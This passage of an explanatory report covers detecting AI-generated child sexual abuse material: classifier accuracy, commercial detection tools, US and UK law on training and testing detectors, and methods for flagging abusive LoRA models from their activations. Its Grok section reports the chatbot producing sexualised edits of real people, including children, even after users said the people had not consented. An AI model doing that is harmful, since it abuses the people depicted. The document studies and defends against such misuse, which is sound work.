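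A generated person has no true age, so the developer can only judge how old the figure looks. The Dutch police reviewers mentioned earlier disagreed about age more than almost anything else. A prompt that gives the person's age as 25 doesn't settle the question if the figure looks 14.

A service that bans all sexual images can avoid much of this difficulty by blocking on the sexual-content detector alone, which in the example above would catch 95% of sexual images of children instead of 82%. It then needs the age estimate only to decide which blocked images to treat as urgent. A service that allows adult content must either accept a wide margin on the age estimate or let some images of older teenagers through.

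### The tools in use

Thorn sells its classifiers under the name Safer Predict. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025), a guide for AI companies, recommends scanning training data, inputs and outputs, and offers the image and video classifier for all three, but gives no error rates. Thorn's report for 2025 says that its software flagged more than 3.84 million files as potential novel CSAM that year. The number of abuse images among flagged files can be much lower than the number of flags. In Amazon's scan of its training data, 99.60% of the flags were wrong, although nothing suggests that Thorn's precision is that low.

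Hive, a content-moderation company, also sells Thorn's classifier. Its chief executive, Kevin Guo, said Hive had tested the tool extensively to reduce errors but would not share the statistics, according to Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024). He added that platforms would not want a tool whose flags were wrong 99 times out of a hundred. This commercial argument is reasonable, but it rules out only a very bad classifier and concerns precision, not recall.

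Google's Content Safety API takes images and videos and returns a review priority. According to OpenAI's guidance, a higher priority means the file is more likely to contain CSAM. The tool is therefore designed to put the most likely abuse first in the queue for human reviewers. A ranking can be very useful for this even if its scores are too unreliable for automatic decisions. A developer who wants to use it to block outputs has to choose a cut-off and measure the errors.

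| Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safer Predict | Images, video, text | Likelihood that the item is CSAM or child exploitation |
| Content Safety API | Images, video | Review priority |
| omni-moderation-latest | Text and images, but text only for sexual content involving minors | Category results |

No independent public test on CSAM appears to exist for any of the three. UK rules may make the need for one more pressing. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), updated in November 2026, recommends that certain services use technology to detect previously unidentified CSAM images. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules apply to large platforms, cover only content that users share publicly, and would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom dropped a similar plan for fraud because it had "a high degree of confidence"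 only in tools for CSAM images.

Ofcom can also order a company to use accredited detection software. The government's accuracy standards for this software came into force in September 2026, but Martin writes that Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* proposed auditing tools on four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. It also asked whether tools that passed should have their performance tested independently. In its advice to the government in May 2026, Ofcom supported the audit and rejected mandatory independent tests, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). If the final standards follow that advice, a tool could be accredited based on its developer's own measurements. An audit can catch a badly designed test, but it is a weaker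 check than running the tool on images its developer has never seen.

AI developers disclose little about how they use these tools. Kale and colleagues write that companies with closed models use safety classifiers on inputs and outputs, but that developers typically publish only high-level descriptions of their safeguards. Some developers test for CSAM with proxy concepts, and others report avoiding such tests. In its guidance, OpenAI recommends that other developers use hash matching, as well as classifiers for novel CSAM, but it gives no error rate for either. Amazon's figures on its training data are more informative because they include both the number of flags and the number that reviewers confirmed. Similar figures for prompts, uploads and outputs would let outsiders estimate each check's precision, but not its recall.

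### Grok and the edited photographs

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok produced the pictures. Computer Weekly cites a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December, in which 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81% showed people presenting as women. Minimal attire includes swimwear, so the 53% figure is better evidence of how people used Grok than of how many of the images were illegal.

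In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of CSAM images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Some of the images may have been sexualised but fall outside some countries' definitions of CSAM.

Many of these cases were not especially hard to detect. The uploaded photographs were ordinary and would have passed any upload check, but users asked for what they wanted in a few plain words and the resulting pictures were sexual. A prompt or output classifier of modest quality should have stopped a large share of them. The public evidence doesn't show whether such checks were missing, switched off or set too loosely. Plaintiffs in a US lawsuit allege that xAI, Grok's developer, failed to use industry-standard safeguards. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards or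 never built them, for the sake of speed and an edgy image. She also cites press reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The lack of effective checks was worse because Grok posted its images as replies on a public network, where other users could see them as soon as the model produced them. With most image generators, the user has to choose to share an image, which gives a platform another chance to scan it.

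Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, it noted that X had taken measures to prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A rule that depends on the user's location is weak protection for the person in the photograph, who may live somewhere else. Grok also comes in three variants, as Vergnolle explains, so a restriction on the account that replies on X does not necessarily apply to the other two.

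The restrictions did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still generated sexualised images on request, even when users said explicitly that the people shown had not consented, which is about as clear a warning as a prompt can contain. The article does not date these tests, so they may predate the further restrictions on Grok that Ofcom disclosed in October 2026.

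By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its legal duties on illegal content. It had also found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on the platform, which X then corrected. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. According to Vergnolle, X's three annual risk reports under EU law never mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk. Neither regulator has published a final decision, so it is unclear how much prompt and output checking they will consider adequate.

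### Where classifiers fall short

Drawn and stylised images are difficult even for good classifiers. A model trained on photographs has learned from real skin, light and bodies, which cartoons depict differently or not at all. Age is even harder to judge than in photographs, because some drawing styles give adults large eyes and small faces. A developer can add drawings to the training data, but must then decide which to label as abusive, and countries disagree about that.

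Medical and family photographs can cause the opposite error. A parent's picture of a rash, taken for a doctor, may show a naked child and resemble an abusive picture to a classifier. It is innocent because of why it was taken, which the file does not show. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* makes a similar point about automated moderation in general. The tool has access only to the post and perhaps some other platform data, but the facts that determine guilt or innocence may lie elsewhere. A service can refuse to edit such a picture with little harm, but it should be much slower to act against the parent.

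Text classifiers tend to work best in the languages that supplied most of their training examples. A classifier with 90% recall overall can have only 50% recall in a language that few users write, so developers need to test each supported language separately. Translating prompts into English first is a low-effort alternative, but it often loses the meaning of slang and coded terms.

An output classifier can also lose recall on images from a new generator, even if nobody has changed the classifier, because the lighting, textures and typical mistakes may differ from those in its training images. Thorn recommends regularly testing classifiers on the outputs of new models. Developers generally may not generate CSAM for this purpose, but they can test the detectors for sexual content and for children separately on legal material from the new generator, such as adult sexual images and ordinary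 pictures of children. A clear drop in either detector's recall would be a reason to delay the generator's release.

None of these checks applies to models that people run on their own computers. In those cases, a classifier can help only if someone later uploads the image to a platform that scans for novel material.

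## What the law allows for training and testing detectors

Verified CSAM would be the best training data for a detector of novel CSAM, but almost nobody may lawfully hold it. The most direct way to test an image generator is to prompt it for CSAM, but if it produces any, the tester has usually committed a crime. Other sensitive data can be accessed lawfully in some way. Kale and colleagues give the example of government secrets, which people can see with the right security clearance, but there is no such clearance for CSAM.

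### Who may hold, train on and generate CSAM

Kale and colleagues set out what four groups may do, mainly from a US perspective.

| | General public | AI developers and hosts | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The two entries marked "generally no" have narrow exceptions. A developer or host may in some cases extract embeddings (numerical descriptions of an image) from CSAM that it has detected on its own service. It can also work with a hotline or the police, who can give it limited access under secure conditions. University researchers have no special status, so without such a partner they are in the same position as the general public.

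A hotline may legally measure how many abuse images a detector finds, but only the police may both do this and prompt a generator to produce such images.

### US law on possession and production

The main federal offences are in the chapter of the U.S. Code titled *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022). Knowingly possessing CSAM carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the child is under 12 or has not reached puberty. The chapter has no exemption for research or building safety tools. Its definition of CSAM includes computer-generated pictures that an ordinary viewer would take for a real child, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act. Stored data also counts if someone could convert it into a picture, so compressing or encrypting a training set does not change its legal status.

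The best-known production offence, which carries at least 15 years in prison, applies to people who use a real child to make an image. A tester who prompts a generator is more likely to break other laws. Saving an output that shows an identifiable child is possession. A separate law, section 1466A of the same title, also covers obscene pictures of children who don't exist, including drawings. Producing one carries at least five years.

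The law on entirely synthetic images is less settled, because the First Amendment limits how far Congress can ban images that involve no real child. Testers can't safely rely on this uncertainty, because they cannot know in advance whether a model will reproduce a real child's face from its training data.

Someone charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to the police and gave the police access. They must not have kept the images or let anyone except the police see them. This can protect an engineer who comes across one or two abuse images while checking a dataset. It does not protect someone building a classifier, because a training set needs thousands of images and anyone who keeps even one to train on loses the defence.

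### Retained reports and NCMEC's hashes

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company that reports CSAM to the CyberTipline must preserve the reported content for one year. The period was 90 days until the REPORT Act of May 2024. A company may keep the content longer to reduce or prevent the online sexual exploitation of children. It must store the files securely and limit employees' access to what preservation requires. Police who receive the images may not give them back to the company, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a summary of the same provision.

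The provision does not mention training, but a company could argue that it is allowed to run an automated training program on the files it has kept, because a better classifier would help prevent exploitation. The limit on access still makes it hard for engineers to look at examples or correct wrong labels, which they normally do many times while building a classifier.

Companies' legal immunity doesn't clearly cover training a classifier either. *18 U.S.C. § 2258B* protects them from lawsuits and criminal charges that arise from their reporting and preservation duties. According to the text published by Lexaris, a company loses this protection if it acts for an unrelated purpose or commits intentional misconduct. Training a classifier is neither reporting nor preservation, though a company could argue that it is related to both. These provisions also apply only to "providers", meaning companies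 that offer communication, storage or computing services to the public, so a laboratory that trains a model but offers no such service may not qualify.

Under the U.S. Code's *Use to combat child pornography of technical elements*, NCMEC may give a company hashes and similar identifiers for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of stopping the online sexual exploitation of children. It may not include the images. A developer can therefore use the hashes to clean training data or block uploads, but not to train a classifier to recognize abuse.

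| Provision | What it allows | Use in building a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Defence to possession | Promptly destroying or reporting one or two images | None |
| Preservation of reported content | Keeping the content for a year, or longer to prevent exploitation | Arguable, but no express permission to train |
| Immunity for providers | Reporting and preserving without legal liability | No clear protection for training |
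| Sharing of NCMEC's hashes | Finding and blocking known material | Cleaning the training data, but no examples to learn from |

A company with a large legal department can accept the risk of the "arguable" entry in this table, but small developers will usually have to treat it as prohibited because the possible penalty is so severe for them.

### Training inside a hotline

The safest way to train a classifier on real CSAM is to send the training program to the hotline or police force that holds the images. The developer writes the program and tests it on harmless pictures. The hotline or police force then runs it on an isolated computer and returns the trained classifier and some statistics, but no images.

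NASK, the Polish research institute that runs the hotline Dyżurnet.pl, published an early example in 2024. Its researchers, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, had no direct access to the images and ran all their programs remotely on an isolated server. After they added adult pornography and harmless pictures to the training set, their best classifier labelled about 90% of the test images correctly. Accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to false alarms on an ordinary platform. The researchers also tried methods that first locate people or body parts. These were less accurate, but their results were easier to interpret, which helps when engineers cannot look at the pictures a classifier got wrong.

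Relying on partners to handle CSAM also slows development. For *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Mithani (2025) interviewed David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, the team has to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to store and review CSAM. Suppose a classifier needs 20 rounds of training and correction. If each round takes one day in-house but two weeks through a partner, using a partner extends the work from 20 days to 40 weeks.

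Few hotlines have the staff to do this for many developers at once. They were set up to assess reports and get images removed, and explaining a classifier's mistakes to engineers takes analysts away from that work. So it makes more sense for a few organisations to train classifiers in this way and license them to others, as Thorn does, than for every AI company to ask NCMEC or the IWF for its own project.

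### Training on embeddings

Embeddings allow a company to use an abuse image to train a classifier without anyone looking at the image again. When the company detects the image, it passes it through an existing neural network and saves the resulting list of, for example, 1,000 numbers, which are the features described in the previous section. It does the same with harmless images, then trains only the last step of the classifier, which in this example means finding 1,000 weights and a constant. The training program needs only the numbers and a label for each image.

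Training a classifier on embeddings takes little compute and exposes nobody to the images, but the classifier can use only the information the embeddings contain. If the network produces almost the same numbers for a 16-year-old and a 20-year-old, no choice of classifier weights will separate them. The developer cannot fix this by training the network, because that requires the images. Embeddings from one network are also useless with another, so a company that moves to a better network has to start collecting again unless it is still allowed to process the original images.

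The legal status of embeddings is also uncertain, because the federal definition of CSAM includes data that someone could convert into a picture. A short embedding that records only general features seems unlikely to qualify, but one detailed enough to reconstruct a recognisable scene might. Kale and colleagues write only that companies "may be allowed" to extract embeddings in certain cases, and the statutes don't support a much stronger claim. A company that does so should guard the embeddings almost as carefully as the images.

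### Training on legal images

A developer with no access to CSAM can still use the combined design from the previous section, a sexual-content detector plus an age estimator. Engineers can legally look at every training image, correct the labels and repeat the work as often as they like.

Even when images are legal, privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US's COPPA protect children's data, so a developer cannot simply collect a few million family photographs to train an age estimator. If the developer leaves out children's pictures for this reason, the estimator may work worst on children, the people it is supposed to protect.

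A developer can use proxy concepts, such as the glasses in the earlier experiments, to choose between two training methods and then apply the better one to real data inside a hotline. A detector trained to recognize glasses is not itself useful for detecting CSAM.

### Having a hotline run the test

Measuring any classifier's recall requires verified CSAM, but the developer doesn't need to hold it. A hotline can run the classifier on its own collection and give the developer only the number of images tested and the number flagged.

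The number of images needed is modest. The margin of error for a recall figure, at the usual 95% confidence, is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of images)

At a measured recall of 90%, the margin of error is about two percentage points with 1,000 images and about eight with 50. A hotline should therefore choose enough images of each important kind, such as older teenagers, drawings and AI-generated pictures. A collection of 10,000 images with only 50 AI-generated ones would give a very precise overall figure but an imprecise one for the AI-generated images, which matter most to an AI developer.

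The images must also be new to the classifier. If the developer trained it on material from the same hotline, the test collection may contain other pictures from the same abuse series, and the measured recall will probably be too high. Splitting the material by series instead of by image would avoid most of this problem. The hotline should also keep the test collection to itself and limit how often each developer can test against it, because a developer who adjusts a classifier after every result gradually fits it to that collection.

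Such a test would partly make up for the lack of a public benchmark. Where the law already lets hotlines train and test detectors, the test would require only money and agreement about who gets to use the service. Testing a generator is legally much harder.

### The UK testing defence

In the UK, as in the US, making CSAM is a crime even if the purpose is to test a safeguard. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* adds that developers cannot find out when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

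Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* are meant to change this. They let the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, create defences by regulation for people whom the government has authorised to test technology. The testing must aim to find out either whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology can be used to do so. A host's examination of a suspicious LoRA would fit the first purpose, and a developer's check of a new image generator would fit the second.

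The defence can cover making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing a model built to generate them, and possessing a manual on child abuse. It can also cover extreme pornography and some offences involving intimate images of adults. Because manuals are text, authorised testers could examine chatbots as well as image generators. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, cites advice on grooming techniques as an example of what they might look for.

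The government has had the power to make regulations since 29 June 2026, but it does not appear to have made any yet, and nobody can rely on the defence until it does. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations. After that, the government can authorise individual testers without a further vote. It can attach conditions, charge fees to cover its costs, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations may also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the conditions.

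The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. This could allow a British hotline to generate CSAM for a test, which no hotline may do according to the access table above. But the group will be limited to "a small number of organisations", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute and the Home Office are to consult industry, child-safety groups, police and academics about researchers' wellbeing and safeguards against leaks.

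The two permitted purposes both concern technology that creates material. Neither covers training a detector or testing one on its own. An authorised developer could probably test a generator together with its output classifier, because the test would still assess whether the whole service can produce CSAM. Keeping the resulting images to train a better classifier is more doubtful. The Act covers activities "in connection with" testing, which might include this, but the regulations would have to make it clear. If they don't, a developer could have to delete the abusive images its classifier missed, even though they would be the best examples for correcting it.

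The defence also applies only to UK offences. A US company with an authorised team in London would still be subject to US law if its American staff took part in the tests or if the team sent images to a server in California. Since most large developers are American, this could limit the effect of the British law considerably.

Another part of the Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a model made or adapted to generate CSAM. This offence, which was not yet in force in late August 2026, has its own defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. That defence could help a host that keeps a suspicious model for analysis, but the host would have to prove its purpose in court after being charged, whereas an authorised tester would know in advance what it may do. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026*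 (2026) confirms that the testing defence can allow relevant organisations to possess such models.

Authorisation allows a company to test but does not require it to. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. When a member of Parliament asked about mandatory tests in January 2026, the minister spoke of ensuring that developers "can" test but did not commit to requiring it (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Requiring tests before the regulations exist would make little sense, because companies would commit an offence whether they tested or not. Once the defence is in effect, the argument for keeping tests voluntary becomes weaker, at least for the largest developers.

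### No general protection in the US

No federal law protects companies or researchers who generate CSAM to test a model. Some states have made exceptions. Mithani reports that Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has one for adversarial testing. But a state exception doesn't change federal law, so a tester in Arkansas could follow state law and still face federal charges.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would protect testers from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. She also described quicker options. The Department of Justice could state in a published "comfort letter" that it will not prosecute genuine safety tests, much as it announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The president could also issue an executive order. But a later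 administration could withdraw either one, and neither would bind state prosecutors. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but that would exclude anyone without the lawyers and contacts to negotiate one.

Recent bills address related problems. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, described earlier, would protect companies that accidentally collect CSAM in their training data, which is very different from producing it deliberately. Senator Mark Warner's 2026 bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would ban federal agencies from buying or using AI that generates synthetic CSAM, and would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to produce benchmarks and tests quickly. Such a benchmark would need either proxies or someone legally allowed to generate synthetic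 CSAM. If the bill passed without protection for testers, agencies would probably have to judge how well models avoid generating CSAM without anyone having tested this directly.

The legal uncertainty also discourages lawful work. Rust-Smith told Mithani that Thorn would do more of its own testing if it were clear which parts were legally risky. Companies say little publicly about their testing. Kale and colleagues looked for public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators and found it for nine. Only two of those, OpenAI's Sora models, had documentation with sections on child safety and CSAM. The other generators may have been tested without any public mention of it, and fear of prosecution would be a good reason not to disclose the testing.

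### How much would direct tests add?

Pfefferkorn says that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders ignore such limits. OpenAI and the Tech Coalition have also asked for clearer legal protection. Their case is strongest for a commercial service with several safeguards, because a proxy test can show that a model can combine two concepts, but not whether the service's refusals and classifiers stop an actual request for CSAM.

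Even there, a developer can learn a lot without producing an image. It can disconnect the generator and send test requests to the prompt classifier alone. It can also ask a hotline to run the output classifier on AI-generated CSAM that the hotline already holds. These tests miss failures that appear only when the parts work together, and old images may not resemble the output of a new model. Generating images is therefore most useful as a last check on a new system, after these tests have found the obvious faults.

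Direct tests are less useful for a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Mithani reports Thorn's view that any model able to draw both a child and a nude adult can combine the two. If that is right, the developer can predict the result of a direct test from two legal ones. An image might persuade a reluctant manager or a court, but it would rarely change what a careful developer should do. For models specially adapted for abuse, researchers are developing tests that don't generate anything.

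Passing a direct test can also give too much confidence. If testers make *n* attempts and none produces CSAM, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 attempts that produce none, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 abusive images from a million similar requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such attempts. These figures hold only if testers prompt the model in the same way as offenders, which they may not. A regulator should therefore treat a passed test as fairly weak evidence of safety, although a failed one is strong evidence of a problem.

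### Misuse, victims and reviewers

The most common objection to an exemption is that offenders could pretend to be testers. Pfefferkorn proposes to protect only people who work for the company concerned or have a contract with it. This would exclude a stranger who claims after an arrest that he was doing research, but not an employee with bad motives or an offender who founds a company. The British approach is safer in this respect because the government has to approve each tester beforehand and can set conditions. A US law could combine the two by requiring testers to register, log every prompt and output, and work in pairs on computers with no internet connection.

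Strict conditions also favour large companies, which can afford secure rooms and lawyers. University researchers and small developers mostly cannot, though they are often the people best placed to criticise a large company's model. Pfefferkorn has encountered the objection, from some members of Congress, that a safe harbour would help large technology companies that deserve punishment instead. But the law already lets those companies sell image generators to the public, and keeping them from testing these products thoroughly would mostly punish the children whom the products might harm.

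Victims' interests are harder to accommodate, and the debate has paid them less attention. An authorised test can produce a new sexual image of a real person, and the risk is greatest with models built for that purpose. According to the UK Government, the IWF found a web page with links to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims. Testing one of those models would create another abuse image of someone already harmed by the circulation of such images, and deleting it afterwards would not remove the need for that person's consent. The model's name, advertisement and sample pictures will often be enough to justify removing it without a test. The regulations could forbid generating a known victim's likeness unless police need it for a case.

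Training raises a similar question, because survivors have rarely had any say in whether a company may use pictures of their abuse to build a product. Some may welcome a use that helps find other children, while others may not want anyone to copy or process the images again for any reason. Kale and colleagues recommend that AI companies ask survivors how incomplete data cleaning affects them. Companies should also ask them about training and testing, ideally while the British government is still writing its conditions.

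Somebody also has to review the results. If 5% of 10,000 test prompts succeed, the test produces 500 new abuse images, and reviewers will see many of them, along with borderline cases. Automated tests and blurred previews can reduce the exposure. But Kale and colleagues note that image generators are vulnerable to unusual prompts, which human testers are better at finding, so software can't do all the work. It would help to require testers to stop as soon as they confirm a failure and to repair the safeguard before continuing. Ten confirmed images are enough to show that a safeguard doesn't work, and the developer would learn little more from the other 490.

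## Detecting abusive models from their weights and activations

Websites that host models receive far more files than anyone can test by hand. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image generators and LoRAs, train hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month. Testers usually find out what a model can do by prompting it and looking at the pictures. This is slow, it works only if they think of the right prompts, and for CSAM it is normally a crime.

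Hosts therefore judge a LoRA mostly by what comes with it. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) describes how Civitai checks each model's file name, tags, metadata and sample images for signs of minors. Civitai reported removing 282 models that could produce CSAM or other exploitative images of children, and it allowed 15 back with added safeguards. But it did not test whether new uploads could produce such images before hosting them, and it said the technology to assess its existing models automatically was lacking. It had experimented with running fixed prompts on a computing cluster and scanning the outputs, but more hardware would not solve the legal problem with that approach.

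LoRAs often come with little information. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on a large hosting platform and found that only 21% came with a detailed training record. The records for another 45% contained little more than the base model, the length of training and one keyword. Uploaders also write the descriptions, so a host needs evidence from the file itself.

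### Hashing the file

A list of cryptographic hashes lets a host block exact copies of known abusive LoRAs, but not altered ones. Hobbyists routinely re-save models in a more compact number format, which gives the file a new hash. Training a second LoRA on the same images also produces a new hash, because each training run starts from different random numbers and ends with different weights.

Perceptual hashes can match an image after small changes, but models have no established equivalent. Kale and colleagues include hashing that tolerates small changes to a model among open research problems. Even a good solution would find only variants of known abusive models, so hosts also need a classifier to detect new ones.

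### Gaussian probing step by step

Each layer of an image generator multiplies its input by a large table of numbers called weights. A LoRA leaves this table, *W*, unchanged and adds a correction to it, which is the product of two much narrower tables:

Δ*W* = *BA*

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. A typical LoRA might store its correction as two tables, one 1,000 × 16 and the other 16 × 1,000. Together they contain 32,000 numbers, which is why LoRA files are so small.

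Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing that measures how this correction changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. It works as follows:

1. Load the LoRA into the base model for which its maker designed it.
2. Draw a sample of random noise, the same starting point the generator uses for any picture. Write no prompt.
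3. Let the model remove the noise in 30 steps, and record the activations of a chosen layer at each step.
4. Average these records over the 30 steps, repeat with several hundred other noise samples, and average over the samples too.
5. Give the result to a simple classifier that has learned from LoRAs with known content.

With *m* noise samples and *T* steps, the averaged feature is

Φ = (1 / *mT*) × Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *H*<sup>(*t*)</sup>(ν<sub>*j*</sub>)

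where ν<sub>*j*</sub> is the *j*-th noise sample and *H*<sup>(*t*)</sup>(ν<sub>*j*</sub>) is the list of activations that it produces at step *t*. Suppose there are two samples and three steps, and one activation has the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the first sample and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the second. Its entry in Φ is the average of all six values, 0.5. The full list has one such entry for each recorded activation.

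Each noise sample would lead to a different picture, so a single record reflects the noise as much as the LoRA. Averaging many records removes most of this variation and leaves the LoRA's consistent effect. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so 512 samples reduce it to about 1/23 of the error from one.

These generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. Gaussian probing never runs the decoder, so it produces no image for anyone to see. Towards the end of the 30 steps, however, memory briefly holds a nearly noise-free compressed version. US law counts some stored data as CSAM if someone could convert it into a picture, so a host should discard these compressed versions immediately, keep only the averages, and take legal advice before it starts probing.

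The method saves more human work than computing time. With 512 samples and 30 steps, the model runs 15,360 times per LoRA, about as many runs as it needs to generate several hundred images. If a graphics processor completes 50 runs a second, each LoRA takes about five minutes, and 300,000 LoRAs would take 35 processors a month. A large host can afford that many processors, but a volunteer-run site may not be able to.

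### What the classifier learns

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on legal material. For each of three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL and the much larger FLUX.1-dev, they used 1,000 LoRAs trained on harmless images and 1,000 trained on adult pornography. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising settings typical of pornographic LoRAs, such as longer training. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on a compressed version of the LoRAs' raw weights.

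One measure of the results was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen LoRA of the kind being sought gets a higher score than a randomly chosen LoRA of any other kind. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but means a host can't use it to predict how many false alarms to expect.

Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test LoRAs came from the same image collections as the training LoRAs. A harder test used only LoRAs from one harmless and one pornographic collection, both left out of training. Gaussian probing still did well, but it beat the raw weights only on SDXL and did worse than them on the other two base models.

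The raw weights' lead on those two models is less impressive than it seems, because a classifier can learn to recognise the style of an image collection instead of its content. To check for this, the researchers tested whether each method could tell apart LoRAs trained on two harmless collections, or on two pornographic ones. A method that responds only to sexual content should fail. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, Gaussian probing performed close to chance, while the raw weights distinguished the collections. On SDXL, Gaussian probing also seemed to use some of the collections' style.

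A test on about a thousand SDXL LoRAs from Civitai revealed another shortcut, the size of each layer's correction. Gaussian probing reached an AUROC of 0.924 and a classifier using the raw weights reached 0.920, but a classifier given only the correction sizes did about as well as the one using raw weights. Makers of pornographic LoRAs on Civitai tend to choose larger files and higher learning rates, which can produce larger corrections. When the researchers gave all corrections the same size, the AUROC for raw weights fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing stayed high at 0.943. Hobbyists' habits change with each new training program, so a classifier that relies on them would probably become less accurate over time.

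Recall also depends on which layers' activations are recorded. An image generator has one part that processes the prompt and another that draws the picture, and some LoRAs change only one of them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, recording activations from both parts raised recall by 28 percentage points over recording from the better single part.

### The test on CSAM LoRAs

For the main test, the researchers accessed 126 LoRAs specialised for CSAM through organisations authorised to hold them. The researchers did not possess these files themselves and generated no images. The harmless and adult LoRAs came from Civitai. The classifier had to classify each LoRA as harmless, adult or CSAM.

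| Base model | CSAM LoRAs found | Lowest plausible recall | Harmless LoRAs classed as CSAM | Adult LoRAs classed as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 85% | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| SDXL | 34 of 34 | 92% | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 96% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

The third column gives the lowest recall at which a perfect result would occur at least one time in 20. The classifier did much worse on the raw weights, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87, because the weights have very many features and it had few CSAM examples to learn from.

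Some of the adult LoRAs classed as CSAM may have been classed correctly. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that their makers could have trained them on abuse images, and recommend examining these files further. The harmless LoRAs are therefore better evidence of the false positive rate. FLUX.1-dev had the highest rate, perhaps partly because the researchers used only four noise samples for it. The model takes a lot of computing to run, and security rules limited the computing they could do around the CSAM LoRAs. A low rate matters most for FLUX models, because they were the base for 69% of the LoRAs in the survey by Africa and colleagues.

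Precision depends on how many uploads are abusive, which is unknown. Suppose a site receives 100,000 LoRAs and 100 of them are specialised for CSAM. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier flags all 100 and about 1,000 others, a precision of 9%. With a false positive rate of 4.2%, it flags about 4,200 others and precision falls to 2%. Both precisions are far too low for automatic bans, but the classifier would reduce the number of files that moderators have to examine closely from 100,000 to between 1,100 and 4,300.

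The perfect recall deserves caution for reasons beyond the small numbers. Several of the CSAM LoRAs may come from the same maker or the same set of abuse images. The researchers split the files at random, so the training set could have included files closely related to those in the test set. They did not repeat the harder test, which leaves out whole collections, on the CSAM LoRAs. They also withheld where these LoRAs came from. If the files came from somewhere other than Civitai, the classifier could have learned to recognise the source instead of the abuse. Authorised organisations could check this by running the classifier on harmless LoRAs from the same places.

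### Reading the weights directly

Africa and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, use a method that doesn't run the model at all. It rests on a simplified picture of what a LoRA learns. Somewhere in each layer, the LoRA has to recognise a cue, *a*, in its input, and then add a particular direction, *w*, to the output. In the simplest case, the correction and its effect on an input *x* are

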